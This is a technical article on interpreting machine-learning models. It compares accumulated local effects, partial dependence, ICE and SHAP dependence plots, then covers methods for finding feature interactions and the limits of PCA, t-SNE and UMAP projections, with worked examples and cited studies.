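Take the model f = x1·x2, and suppose that x1 always equals x2 and is uniform between 0 and 1. With five intervals, rows between 0.4 and 0.6 have an average x2 of 0.5. Moving x1 from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore raises the prediction by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average. This table shows the whole calculation, before the final shift, with partial dependence for comparison:

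| Interval of x1 | Average x2 | Average change in prediction | ALE at upper end | Partial dependence at upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

For each feature, the ALE curve is x²/2 and the partial dependence curve is x/2. At x1 = 1, partial dependence averages the predictions over all values of x2 from 0 to 1, though x2 is always 1 when x1 is 1. The two ALE curves add up to x², which is the model's prediction for every real case. The two partial dependence curves add up to x, which is 0.25 too high when both features are 0.5.

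If two features are always equal, their ALE curves add up to the change in the model's prediction as both features increase together. The model (x1² + x2²)/2 makes the same predictions as x1·x2 for every case that can occur. Both models have an ALE curve of x²/2 for each feature, but their partial dependence curves are x²/2 + 1/6 for the first model and x/2 for x1·x2. ALE is still somewhat arbitrary, because the model x1² also makes the same predictions, but its ALE curves attribute the whole effect to x1.

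In Apley's simulations, the ALE curves came close to the true line for x1 and the true parabola for x2, for the tree and in all 50 neural network runs. ALE works here because each step compares two predictions for the same row, so the x2² term cancels when only x1 changes. The conditional average also avoids empty regions, but it adds x2's effect to x1's curve. If the function is x1·x2 and the two features are always equal, the conditional average gives x² for each feature, which counts the effect twice.

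ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. It needs 2n predictions for one feature, however many intervals the analyst chooses. Apley timed the methods on a boosted tree model of the incomes of 30,162 people. On a laptop, each ALE curve took about 9 seconds, and each partial dependence curve with 100 points took about 9 minutes. For a plot of two features, the times were 15 seconds and 35 minutes. The plots were nearly identical, though. Grömping also found fairly similar ALE and partial dependence curves for a random forest that predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars, even though some of its features have correlations above 0.9. Correlated features can make partial dependence misleading, but they don't always.

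Opposite effects can cancel in an ALE curve, as they can in a partial dependence curve. In Goldstein's simulation, each interval of X2 contains about as many rows with slope 5 as with slope −5, so both curves are flat. A flat ALE curve is therefore no better evidence that a feature does not matter than a flat partial dependence curve is.

Critics object that an ALE curve is harder to read as an effect across the feature's whole range, because it adds up changes computed from different rows in each interval. In the x1·x2 example, the curve is x²/2, but the prediction for any single case follows a straight line as x1 changes and x2 stays fixed. The difference in the curve's height between 0.1 and 0.9 is therefore not the change to expect in a single case. Molnar and colleagues accordingly describe ALE as an interpretation for each interval.

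Grömping goes further and calls ALE plots defective when features are both correlated and interact. Her simulated outcome is 200 + X1 − 0.5·X2 + 0.1·X1·X2, where X1 has a mean of 10 and X2 has a mean of 50. The partial dependence curve of X2 has a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation between the features. The slope of the ALE curve depends on it:

| Correlation | ALE slope at X2 = 40 | ALE slope at X2 = 60 | Partial dependence slope |
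|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

The formula is the same in all three rows. When the features are correlated, ALE moves part of the interaction into X2's curve, which Grömping considers unacceptable in a plot of a main effect. She recommends partial dependence with ICE lines and dots for the real cases.

Apley anticipated this objection. He considers the function x1·x2 when both features have a standard normal distribution and a correlation of ρ. The partial dependence curve of x1 is flat. The ALE curve is ρ·(x1² − 1)/2, a U shape when ρ is positive (the 2016 paper leaves out the division by 2). If ρ is large, x2 usually has the same sign as x1, so a higher x1 usually raises the prediction when x1 is positive and lowers it when x1 is negative. The U shape shows this pattern, while the flat line describes hardly any cases.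 Apley adds that it is unclear whether main effects mean much here, and that an analyst should look at both features together anyway.

His argument also rebuts much of the objection about the whole range. If a case with x1 = 0.1 never has x2 = 0.9, a curve that follows it to x1 = 0.9 describes something that does not happen. Grömping's criticism is strongest for models that extrapolate sensibly, such as a linear model of the correct form. Her own results are less favourable to partial dependence when the model is a random forest. In the worse of her two forests, the partial dependence curve was almost flat in the middle of the range, while the ALE curve had roughly the true slope there, although neither curve was right near the ends.

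For a flexible model with strongly correlated features, ALE seems the safer first plot. It is less suitable for learning how the model would treat unusual cases, because it is designed to leave them out. It also needs the categories of a categorical feature to have an order, so it suits season better than country of birth.

### SHAP dependence plots

A SHAP dependence plot is a plot of relevance scores. The analyst computes the Shapley value of one feature for every row and draws one dot per row, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. She can then colour the dots by the value of a second feature.

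In the example model f = x1 + 3·x2·x3, the Shapley value of x2 is 1.5·x2·x3. All dots at x2 = 0 have a score of zero, while those at x2 = 1 spread vertically from −1.5 to 1.5, so the plot looks like a bow tie. Colouring the dots by x3 shows that the scores rise with x2 when x3 is positive and fall when x3 is negative. Colouring them by x1 shows no pattern. In the additive model g, all the dots for x2 lie on one line.

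When features are independent, vertical spread in the dots shows that the feature interacts with another, and a clear colour pattern suggests which one. The colour is an advantage over plain ICE lines, although the analyst could colour those too. Colouring fails for h, as it does with ICE. The Shapley value of x1 in h is x1·x2·x3/3, so dots with a high x2 appear both above and below zero, depending on x3.

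The spread of the dots also understates the interaction, because Shapley values split it equally between the features involved. In the formula behind Goldstein's simulation, the dots for X2 lie on two crossing lines with slopes of 2.5 and −2.5, while the ICE lines have slopes of 5 and −5.

Vertical spread in the dots can reveal an interaction, but its absence does not rule one out, because dependence between features can remove the spread altogether. For f = x1·x2 with x1 always equal to x2, every row has a Shapley value of x²/2 − 1/6, which matches the ALE curve after its final shift. The model consists only of an interaction, yet the dots lie on a single curve because rows with the same x1 also have the same x2.

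Padmanabhan and colleagues draw a related graphic, the beeswarm plot, for their heart disease model. Each feature has a horizontal strip with one dot per patient. A dot's horizontal position shows the Shapley value, and its colour shows whether the patient's value of that feature is high or low. Higher age generally goes with higher predicted risk, but the size of the effect varies, and they take this as a sign that age interacts with other factors. The plot cannot show which factors, because colour already represents age.

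Dots take up less room than lines, so a SHAP dependence plot stays readable with more rows than an ICE plot does. But the SHAP plot shows each case at only one value of the feature, so Jane, the data scientist at the lender, would still need her ICE curve.

The calculation can take a lot of computing time. Without shortcuts, the analyst needs an average prediction for each of the bicycle model's 2,048 groups of features, and a new set of averages for every row in the plot.

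### Choosing among the four techniques

In the table below, n is the number of rows, K is the number of feature values the analyst evaluates, and d is the number of features in the model.

| Technique | What it draws | Cost for one feature | What happens to interactions | What happens with dependent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | One average curve | K·n predictions | Opposite effects can cancel | The average includes cases that may never occur |
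| ICE | One line per row | K·n predictions | Lines differ in shape, but the other feature has no name unless the analyst guesses it; many rows become clutter | Lines pass through empty regions, which dots at the real values can expose |
| ALE | One curve of accumulated changes | 2n predictions | Opposite effects can cancel | Predictions stay near real cases, but part of an interaction enters the curve, and reading it across the whole range is harder |
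| SHAP dependence | One dot per row | Up to 2^d average predictions per row, without shortcuts | Dots spread vertically, and colour may identify the other feature; slopes understate the effect | Scores depend on how the method averages over unknown features, and the spread can disappear |

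## What tests on fitted models show about plots of several features

A curve for one feature can reveal that an interaction exists, but not what form it takes. To see the form, the analyst has to vary two features together. She chooses, say, 20 values for each feature and computes the partial dependence for all 400 combinations. A heatmap shows each result as a coloured square, while a surface plot shows it as height. Because the surface is drawn in perspective, its peaks can hide what lies behind them.

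Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), in *FINCH*, use a heatmap to plot passenger class and age for a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. They judge that the heatmap contains more information than a pair of curves but takes considerably longer to interpret, though they did not measure reading times.

A heatmap of two features has no axis left for a third. If the analyst puts three features on the axes of a cube and uses colour for the prediction, the outer points hide the inner ones. If she animates a heatmap as the third feature changes, viewers have to remember earlier frames to compare them with the current one. A row of heatmaps, each for a different value of the third feature, lets viewers compare them side by side but skips the values in between. For h = x1·x2·x3, three panels would be enough. At x3 = 1 the heatmap of x1 and x2 is a saddle, at x3 = 0 it is flat,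 and at x3 = −1 it is a saddle again, with the high and low corners swapped.

Rows of panels also work with curves. In *How much do we see?*, Szepannek and Lübke (2023) trained a random forest to predict default on 1,000 German loans. They drew the effect of loan duration in a separate panel for each status of the applicant's bank account. Predicted risk rises with duration in every panel, and more steeply for accounts with a low or negative balance.

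### Panel counts and thinning data

A model with 10 features has 45 pairs and 120 triples of features, while a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. An analyst who spent ten seconds on a heatmap of each pair in the larger model would need almost 14 hours, and each triple would need a row of panels.

The data also thin out as the number of features in a plot grows. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows, spread evenly, and the analyst divides the range of each feature into ten bins:

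| Features in the plot | Cells | Average rows per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

Real data are spread less evenly, so some cells are crowded and many are empty. A partial dependence heatmap does not show this, because it colours every square, including those where the model had no real cases to learn from. Methods that use only real rows avoid this problem, but they quickly run out of rows.

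### How much of a model one plot recovers

Szepannek and Lübke measure how closely a partial dependence function matches the model's own predictions. Their measure, Υ (upsilon), works like R²:

`Υ(S) = 1 − E[(f(X) − PD_S(X_S))²] / E[(f(X) − E[f(X)])²]`

Υ is 1 if the plot matches the model's prediction for every row, and 0 if it does no better than always using the model's average prediction. The calculation doesn't use the actual outcomes, so a plot can have a high Υ for a bad model. For a table of n rows, it takes about n² predictions, so Szepannek and Lübke suggest using a random sample of rows when n is large.

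The procedure starts with the feature that has the highest Υ and repeatedly adds whichever feature raises Υ most. An earlier paper, *How Much Can We See?*, applies the same procedure to a random forest that predicts Boston house prices from 15 features, compared with 20 in the credit model.

| Features in the partial dependence function | Υ, credit model | Υ, house-price model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
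| 2 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

For the house prices, a heatmap of two features recovers about three quarters of the variation in the predictions. For the credit model, the chosen pair recovers less than a third, and reaching 80% takes nine features, too many to draw in one plot. There is no agreed level of Υ that counts as a sufficient explanation.

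For independent features, Υ is the share of the variance that belongs to the components in the plot. The example model f = x1 + 3·x2·x3 has a variance of 1/3 from x1 and 1 from the interaction, which gives these values:

| Plot | Υ |
|---|---|
| x1 | 25% |
| x2 | 0% |
| x3 | 0% |
| x1 and x2 | 25% |
| x1 and x3 | 25% |
| x2 and x3 | 75% |

In this example, the stepwise search would pick x1 first and then consider only pairs that include x1, so it would miss the best pair. The pair it found for the credit model may therefore not be the best one either.

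Υ also measures one partial dependence function at a time, while an analyst can look at several plots. No single plot of f scores above 75%, but the curve for x1 and the heatmap for x2 and x3 together contain the whole model, and the reader only has to add them. For the credit model, the Υ values of the twenty one-feature curves add up to 0.61. If the features were independent, someone who could add all twenty curves exactly would recover 61% of the variation, twice as much as the chosen pair shows. This figure is rough because the features of real loans depend on one another. For the Boston houses the same sum is 1.25, which cannot be a share of the variation and shows how much the curves overlap.

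All these figures hold only if a person reads the plots perfectly. Szepannek left open in 2019 how much of that 61% a person could get by combining plots. The tests of the tools described below do not answer this question, because most of them compare plots with models by computer, and the only one that involved people collected the impressions of five experts.

### Choosing which pairs to plot

Since nobody will look at 4,950 heatmaps, the analyst needs a way to choose. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic compares the partial dependence of a pair with the sum of the two separate curves:

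`H² = Σ (PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k)² / Σ (PD_jk)²`

The sums run over the rows of the data, after each function is shifted to have a mean of zero. If the two features do not interact, the two curves add up to the surface and H² is zero. In f, H² is 1 for x2 and x3 and zero for the other two pairs, so it identifies the heatmap that shows the interaction.

But the denominator of H² includes the main effects of the two features, so H² does not measure the strength of the interaction alone. For the model x1 + x2 + x1·x2, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, H² is 0.14. If both main effects shrink to a tenth of their size, H² rises to 0.94, although the interaction is unchanged. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) reports the same problem in simulations. In one, H² was close to 1 for two interactions, although one was twice as strong as the other. Ranking pairs by H² can therefore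 put a weak interaction between unimportant features above a strong one between important features.

For h, the pairwise statistic is zero divided by zero, because every two-feature surface is flat. Another version compares one feature with all the others at once and equals 1 for each feature of h. The analyst can learn from this that x1 interacts with at least one other feature, but not which features to plot with it.

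There is no standard threshold for a high value either. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* proposes a procedure, PINT, to set one. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model, and measures how much each feature's ICE lines differ in shape. A feature counts as interacting only if its lines differ more in the original model than in, say, 95% of the retrained ones. In a simulation with four features, only x1 and x2 interacted, x3 was almost a copy of x2, and x4 had no effect. PINT almost always selected x1 and x2 and never selected x3 or x4, while the H-statistic was above zero even for x4. The drawback is the computation needed for all the retraining.

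With a score for every pair of features, the analyst can display many results at once. According to Kleinau and colleagues, Alan Inglis and co-workers do this with matrices of partial dependence plots and network diagrams. In a network, each feature is a point, and lines connect the features that interact. In *VINE*, Britton (2019) objects that an earlier network of this kind, by Giles Hooker, shows which features interact but not what form the interactions take.

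A matrix of heatmaps does show the form. *How Much Can We See?* includes one for four features of the Boston model, with a heatmap for each of the six pairs. It shows that predicted prices are highest where homes have many rooms and few residents have a low social status. Readers can take in six heatmaps, but a matrix for all 15 features would have 105, and it would still cover only pairs.

### Grouping curves by shape

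Instead of choosing pairs in advance, an analyst can start from the ICE lines and look for groups of rows that the model treats alike. Britton's tool, VINE, does this for each feature as follows:

1. Compute an ICE line for every row.
2. Group lines with similar slopes. (Grouping them by height instead gave clusters that Britton considered clearly wrong.)
3. For each group, find the single condition on another feature that best separates its rows from the rest, such as "not a working day".
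4. Merge groups whose conditions are nearly the same.
5. Draw the average curve of each remaining group over the ordinary partial dependence curve.

Britton tried VINE on 17,379 hours of bicycle rentals. The partial dependence curve for the hour of the day has large peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE separates weekends and holidays into a group where rentals rise more steadily and the peaks are much weaker. The analyst does not need to suspect beforehand that working days matter. VINE also shows that predicted rentals climb especially high with the "feels-like" temperature on warm winter days. A company that reduced its fleet every winter might miss this demand.

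VINE describes each group with only one condition, so it can describe weekends or winter, but not winter weekends. Like ICE lines, it also uses artificial cases. An early version found a group with unusually low rentals in spring between July and December, a combination of season and month that cannot occur.

To test how faithful the plots are, Britton wrote a program that estimates the model's predictions from them. For each row, it finds the relevant curve for every feature, reads off how much that feature raises or lowers the prediction, and adds these amounts to the average prediction. It then compares the total with the model's actual prediction. On data about bicycles, Boston houses and diabetes, VINE's curves reproduced the predictions better than partial dependence curves did. They also beat ICE lines on two of the three datasets, although ICE lines are specific to each row.

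Britton suspects that extrapolation makes ICE lines unstable. Double counting may be another cause. In f, if each line is centred on its own mean, the lines for x2 and x3 both contain the full interaction, so the program's total is x1 + 6·x2·x3. This total overshoots the model by 3·x2·x3. The partial dependence curves add up to x1 and fall short by the same amount, so both totals have an R² of 0.25.

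Britton calls the result of this test an information ceiling, meaning an upper limit on what a reader could get from the plots by adding them up. He uses the term because he does not expect people to read the curves as accurately as a program can, and they may get much less.

Herbinger and colleagues criticise how VINE groups lines. The user has to choose the number of groups, and because VINE finds the condition for each group separately, the conditions can overlap. In their simulation, VINE correctly separated rising lines from falling ones when they asked for two groups. When they asked for five, VINE merged them into three, and two of these still mixed lines of different shapes.

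### Splitting the data into regions

REPID, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, avoids overlapping conditions by searching for the conditions directly. It explains one feature at a time:

1. Compute the ICE lines and subtract each line's own mean, so that only differences in shape remain.
2. Try every possible cut on every other feature. For each cut, measure how far the lines on either side lie from the average line on that side.
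3. Keep the cut that leaves the least variation in total.
4. Repeat the search within each part, and stop when further cuts bring little improvement or a part has too few rows.
5. Draw the average curve for each final region.

In a simulation with 500 rows, the slope of x2 depended strongly on x3 and less strongly on x1. REPID first cut the data on x3, which removed 83.5% of the variation between the lines. It then cut both halves on x1, producing four regions and bringing the total removed to 97.5%. It made no cuts on features outside the interaction.

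REPID worked less completely on real data. Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on 891 Titanic passengers and asked how age affected the predicted chance of survival. The overall curve falls until about age 20 and then levels off. REPID split the passengers mainly by sex, class and fare. For women in the upper and middle classes, or with expensive tickets, predicted survival is high at every age. For men in the middle and lower classes, it drops steeply between infancy and the twenties. These regions account for 64% of the variation between the lines, so the averages still hide the other 36%.

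REPID works best when an effect changes abruptly. In f, the slope of x2 is 3·x3, which changes gradually. Cutting at x3 = 0 gives two regions with average slopes of −1.5 and 1.5 and removes 75% of the variation. Four equal regions remove 94% and eight remove 98%. Matching the model more closely therefore requires more plots with fewer rows in each. A single heatmap of x2 and x3 would show the full interaction.

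A search that makes one cut at a time can also miss interactions altogether. The slope of h with respect to x1 is x2·x3. After any first cut on x2 or x3, the average slope on both sides is still zero, so the cut doesn't reduce the variation. Two cuts, one on each feature, would separate rising lines from falling ones, but the search has no basis for choosing the first.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, from the same research group, introduces GADGET, which extends REPID to several features at once. REPID usually finds different regions for each feature, which is confusing when an analyst wants to study several. GADGET adds up the variation for all the chosen features and looks for cuts that reduce the total, so their curves share one set of regions. It can also use ALE curves or Shapley values instead of ICE lines. In the bicycle data, separating working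 days from other days gives two hour-of-day curves that describe their own rows far better than the single average curve does.

The choice of curve matters when features are correlated. In one simulation, the correct cut was on x3, which had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. With a neural network, GADGET made its first cut on x3 in all 30 runs when it used ALE, in 97% of runs with Shapley values, and in 70% with partial dependence. At correlations of 0.7 or less, all three versions made the correct first cut in every run.

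Another simulation tested higher-order interactions by making the slope of x1 depend on four other features, which divided the data into five regions. For a boosted tree model, GADGET usually found the correct number of regions with partial dependence. With ALE, it produced a median of seven regions and as many as 15. With Shapley values calculated only once, it usually stopped at two, because Shapley values share interactions equally between features, which gives higher-order interactions less weight. Recalculating the values after each cut fixed this but took more computing time. The simulation was a favourable case for the method because, unlike with h, every correct cut reduced the variation immediately.

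Kozlova, Helo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Importance*, propose a single index for checking whether regions are necessary before looking for them. They divide the data into regions, calculate each feature's share of the importance in each one, and measure how much the shares differ between regions. If one feature has 80% of the importance in one region and 20% in another, and a second feature has the rest, the index is 0.6.

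The index does not detect a change in an effect's direction. In Kozlova and colleagues' model of the carbon footprint of wooden pallets, reusing a pallet more often lowers emissions if pallets end up in landfill but raises them if pallets are burnt for energy, because the accounting rules credit burnt wood with replacing fossil fuel. The index for the method of disposal is only 0.03, since the number of uses matters about equally under both methods. A regional plot would show one curve falling and the other rising. The index also needs a lot of data. Kozlova and colleagues found it clearly unreliable with 100 simulated cases and five regions, or about 20 cases per region, and they recommend starting with about 10,000 cases.

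### Adding one condition at a time

FINCH, a tool by Kleinau and colleagues, explains a single case rather than the whole model. The user chooses one feature for the horizontal axis, then adds the case's other features one by one. After each addition, FINCH keeps only the rows that resemble the case in the chosen features and plots their average prediction.

In the bicycle data, a FINCH user examines an hour on a winter weekend. The user starts with the curve for the hour of the day, which peaks at the rush hours. Adding the weekend replaces these peaks with a broad one in the afternoon. Adding winter lowers the curve overall, but morning rentals fall further than the general effect of winter would suggest, and evening rentals are slightly higher than it would suggest. FINCH shows only the newest, previous and original curves so that the plot stays readable.

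FINCH lets the user add as many features as she likes, but the plot varies only one of them and holds the others at the values of the chosen case. She would need eight curves to cover weekdays and weekends in all four seasons, and every further feature with two values would double that number. FINCH therefore shows higher-order interactions by leaving out most of the model. A plot for winter weekends, for example, doesn't show how the model treats summer weekdays.

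FINCH uses only real rows, so it never runs the model on unrealistic combinations such as July in winter, but this limits its sample size. To keep enough data, it includes the 5% of rows most similar to the case, and at least 50. In the bicycle data, 5% is about 695 rows, or 29 for each hour of the day, while 50 rows would give only about two per hour. If few rows match the case well, FINCH adds less similar ones, and the conditions on the plot then hold only approximately. Coloured strips beside the plot show how closely the rows match.

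Like any conditional average, FINCH's curves also include the effects of other features. Kleinau and colleagues note that first-class passengers on the Titanic were probably privileged in other ways that improved their chances of survival, and the curve for class includes those advantages.

In an optional view, FINCH separates the main effect of the newest feature from its interaction with the earlier ones. It calculates how much the new condition raises or lowers the average prediction, shifts the previous curve by that amount, and treats any remaining gap between the shifted curve and the new one as interaction. As with other conditional averages, correlated features can produce such a gap even in an additive model.

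Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five machine-learning experts, one of whom had advised on its design. The experts learned the tool on the bicycle data and then used it on their own with a model of diabetes risk, thinking aloud as they worked. All of them quickly understood the idea of selecting similar rows for one feature. Some took longer to follow what happened when they added more features, but with some help they all interpreted the plots. They gave the tool an average score of 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

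All five experts struggled with the view that separates main effects from interactions, which was the hardest part of FINCH, and three eventually felt they understood it. Five people are too few to estimate how common this difficulty is, and the study did not compare FINCH with other plots or report how many questions the experts answered correctly. But all five had a lot of experience in machine learning, and four already knew partial dependence plots. Kleinau and colleagues concluded that the view might need a major redesign or a longer tutorial.

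## What theorems say about drawing many dimensions in two

A partial dependence plot shows one or two features that the analyst chooses, whereas a projection uses all the features at once. It draws each case as a point on a two-dimensional plot, so that similar cases end up near one another. The axes rarely stand for anything as simple as age or temperature, and the plot doesn't have to show the prediction.

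Researchers often use such maps to picture how a model represents its data. Before making its prediction, a neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) maps 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a vector of 768 numbers. On a good map, paragraphs that the model represents in similar ways lie close together, but reducing 768 dimensions to two loses some of the information in the vectors.

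### Distances that do not fit in a plane

In a plane, at most three points can be equally far from one another, as in the corners of an equilateral triangle. In space the limit is four, and in D dimensions it is D + 1. Ten equally different groups of cases therefore need at least nine dimensions to be shown at equal distances. A flat map has to place some of them closer together than others, and a reader may mistake those unequal distances for a fact about the data.

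Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, generated ten clusters of this kind in ten dimensions. They flattened each cluster separately, then moved the flat clusters as rigid pieces to match the original distances as well as possible. The clusters formed a ring with a radius of about 4.4. They averaged about 7.3 across, so the ring had room for only about four (2π × 4.4 / 7.3), and the ten overlapped. Specialists call this shortage of space the crowding problem. Doubling the target distances between clusters removed almost all of the overlap but exaggerated how far apart the clusters were.

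How many dimensions would be enough? A lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984 gives a guarantee for any set of n points. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, quote it in this form:

`k ≥ 12·ln(n) / ε²`

For 10,000 points, some map into about 11,000 dimensions changes every squared distance by at most 10%. A more exact version of the bound, 4·ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3) for n points and a tolerance of ε, gives about 7,900. If the tolerance applies to the distances themselves rather than their squares, about 2,300 dimensions are enough.

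These figures are sufficient for every dataset, but a particular dataset may need far fewer dimensions. Points that lie on a flat sheet need only two. For data with 1,000 features, the lemma doesn't reduce the number of dimensions needed at this tolerance, because the analyst could keep all 1,000. Kasper Larsen and Jelani Nelson proved in 2017 that, for the hardest datasets, the necessary number of dimensions grows with the logarithm of n. So no algorithm can keep all distances nearly intact in two dimensions for every dataset.

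### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis, or PCA, dates from the early twentieth century and works like a shadow. The steps are:

1. Subtract each feature's mean, so that the cloud of points has its centre at zero.
2. Find the direction in which the points vary most.
3. Among the directions at right angles to the first, find the one in which they vary most.
4. Plot each case by its position along these two directions.

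Each axis of a PCA plot is a weighted sum of the original features. Of all maps built from such sums, PCA keeps the most variance, and the analyst can report how much. In two sets of gene-activity measurements from single cells, which de Bodt and colleagues had already reduced to 50 dimensions, the first two axes held about 49% of the variance. They held 6.6% for the Wikipedia paragraphs and only 5.8% for the genotypes of 3,450 people from 26 populations.

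PCA discards variation in the other directions, so two points can overlap on the map and still be far apart in the original data. In the genotype map, one group of people overlapped with the others until the third component separated it. Coda's ten clusters also overlap heavily under PCA.

A map that captures a low share of the variance can still be useful, because PCA is designed to find an informative view and most views are uninformative. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984 that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look like a sample from a normal distribution, a featureless cloud. The theorem applies when most points are about equally far from the centre and most pairs of points are nearly at right angles as seen from it.

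Suppose two equally large clusters in 1,000 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 10 units apart. Projecting them onto a random direction typically leaves the centres only 0.3 units apart, so the clusters merge into one. But the variance of the combined data is 26 along the line between the centres and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Given enough cases, PCA finds this line and separates the clusters completely, although the first component holds only 2.5% of the total variance.

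### t-SNE and UMAP

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, in 2008. It gives up most distances in order to keep neighbours together:

1. For each case i, convert its distances d to the other cases into shares that add up to one: `p_j|i = exp(−d_ij²/2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik²/2σ_i²)`. Near neighbours get large shares and distant cases get almost nothing.
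2. Choose the width σ_i for each case so that every case has about the same effective number of neighbours. The analyst sets this number, called the perplexity.
3. Combine the two shares for each pair into one number, `p_ij = (p_j|i + p_i|j) / 2n`.
4. Place all the cases on the map and calculate a similar number q_ij for each pair, this time in proportion to `1 / (1 + distance²)`.
5. Move the points little by little to reduce `Σ p_ij·log(p_ij/q_ij)`.

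The sum in the last step becomes large when close neighbours are far apart on the map. It increases much less when the distance between two unrelated cases is wrong, so those distances can be badly wrong.

The formula in step 4 deals with crowding. An earlier version of the method, from 2002, used exp(−distance²) instead. A pair with one hundredth of the weight of two coinciding points lies about 2.1 units apart on the map under the earlier formula, and almost 10 units apart under the t-SNE formula. Moderately different cases can therefore move far apart, which leaves room for the near neighbours.

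UMAP, which Leland McInnes and co-workers introduced in 2018, links each case to its nearest neighbours. It then pulls linked cases together and pushes cases apart until the layout settles. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP pulls harder than t-SNE and therefore draws tighter clusters, while most other differences between the two matter little. Both methods can produce different layouts from different starting positions.

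| Method | What it keeps | What it lets go |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | As much variance as two weighted sums of features can hold | All differences in other directions |
| t-SNE | Near neighbours, including those in small clusters | Distances between clusters, and how strongly clusters separate |
| UMAP | Near neighbours, in tighter and often larger clusters | Much the same as t-SNE |

De Bodt and colleagues measured the trade-off by comparing six methods on four datasets. They counted how many of each case's ten nearest neighbours in the original data were also among its ten nearest on the map, and calculated the correlation between the original distances and the map distances. t-SNE kept the most neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method designed to reproduce all distances, had the highest correlations.

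Which loss matters depends on the data. The t-SNE and UMAP maps of Wikipedia had clear clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics, whereas the PCA map was blurred. For cells from brain tissue grown in the laboratory over 120 days, t-SNE and UMAP emphasised separate clusters and did not show the continuous development. On the genotype maps, a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two, which makes human populations look more separate than they are.

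### Keeping only the neighbours

Since t-SNE and UMAP do not try to keep distances, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma says little about them. Snoeck and colleagues asked whether a map could at least keep neighbours close and everyone else farther away. They start from a graph, a list of which pairs of points are neighbours, and look for a map with some radius r such that:

`neighbours: distance < r`

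`non-neighbours: distance ≥ α·r`

If α is 1 or more, a reader could recover the whole list of neighbours by measuring distances on the map. A smaller α allows the distances between neighbours to overlap with those between non-neighbours.

Even this can fail with seven points. Suppose α is 1 and one case has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. All six must lie within r of the central case. At least two of them are then no more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, so they are also within r of each other and look like neighbours. A plane has room for only five such neighbours, while three-dimensional space has room for twelve. Whether people read the third dimension accurately is a question for experiments.

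The general result is that, for almost all graphs, the number of dimensions has to grow with the logarithm of the number of points:

`dimension ≥ (ln(n) − 2·ln(2)) / (2·ln(8/α))`

This result holds for any space where distances can be measured, so it uses a general notion of dimension, based on how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball. A plane has dimension 3 by this measure. For 10,000 points and α = 1, the formula gives a minimum dimension of only 1.9, and it does not rule out a flat map until n passes about a million. The bound for Euclidean space, where people draw, is far stricter. With α = 1, almost all graphs need at least about n/15 dimensions, or more than 660 for 10,000 points.

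The n/15 bound holds for almost all graphs, but most graphs have far more connections than an analyst usually cares about when drawing a t-SNE map. In a graph picked at random from all possible graphs, each of the 10,000 points has about 5,000 neighbours, while the analyst usually cares about a few dozen. The bound does not apply to random graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, where the dimension needed still grows without limit, but very slowly, roughly as ln(n)/ln(ln(n)). Real data are not random graphs either, and points along a chain or a ring fit easily on a page.

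The difficulty remains when the data form clusters. Suppose all cases within a cluster are neighbours of one another, and some pairs from different clusters are neighbours too. Two members of the same cluster then have different neighbours outside it. If α is greater than 1, these two members must lie at least (α − 1)·r apart, because one is within r of some outside case and the other is at least α·r away from it. The map has to fit all these slightly different positions into one small area, and the number of dimensions needed again grows with ln(n).

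The theorems therefore show that no method can keep every neighbourhood of every dataset in two dimensions, but we can infer much less from them about any particular map. Snoeck and colleagues leave open which properties of real data make a faithful map possible, and what fraction of neighbourhoods a flat map can keep if it doesn't have to keep them all. For now, an analyst has to measure that fraction on her own map.

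### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Other results concern t-SNE itself, and the most important one follows from step 1 of the algorithm. If every squared distance increases by the same constant C, every term in the formula for the shares is multiplied by exp(−C/2σ_i²). This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the shares and everything t-SNE calculates from them stay the same.

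We can see the effect by starting with two clusters, in which members of the same cluster are 1 unit apart and members of different clusters are 2 units apart, and adding 100 to every squared distance. The silhouette score in the table measures separation as (b − a)/b, where a is the average distance to a case's own cluster and b is the larger average distance to the other cluster.

| Dataset | Distance within a cluster | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
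|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| After adding 100 to squared distances | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.015 |

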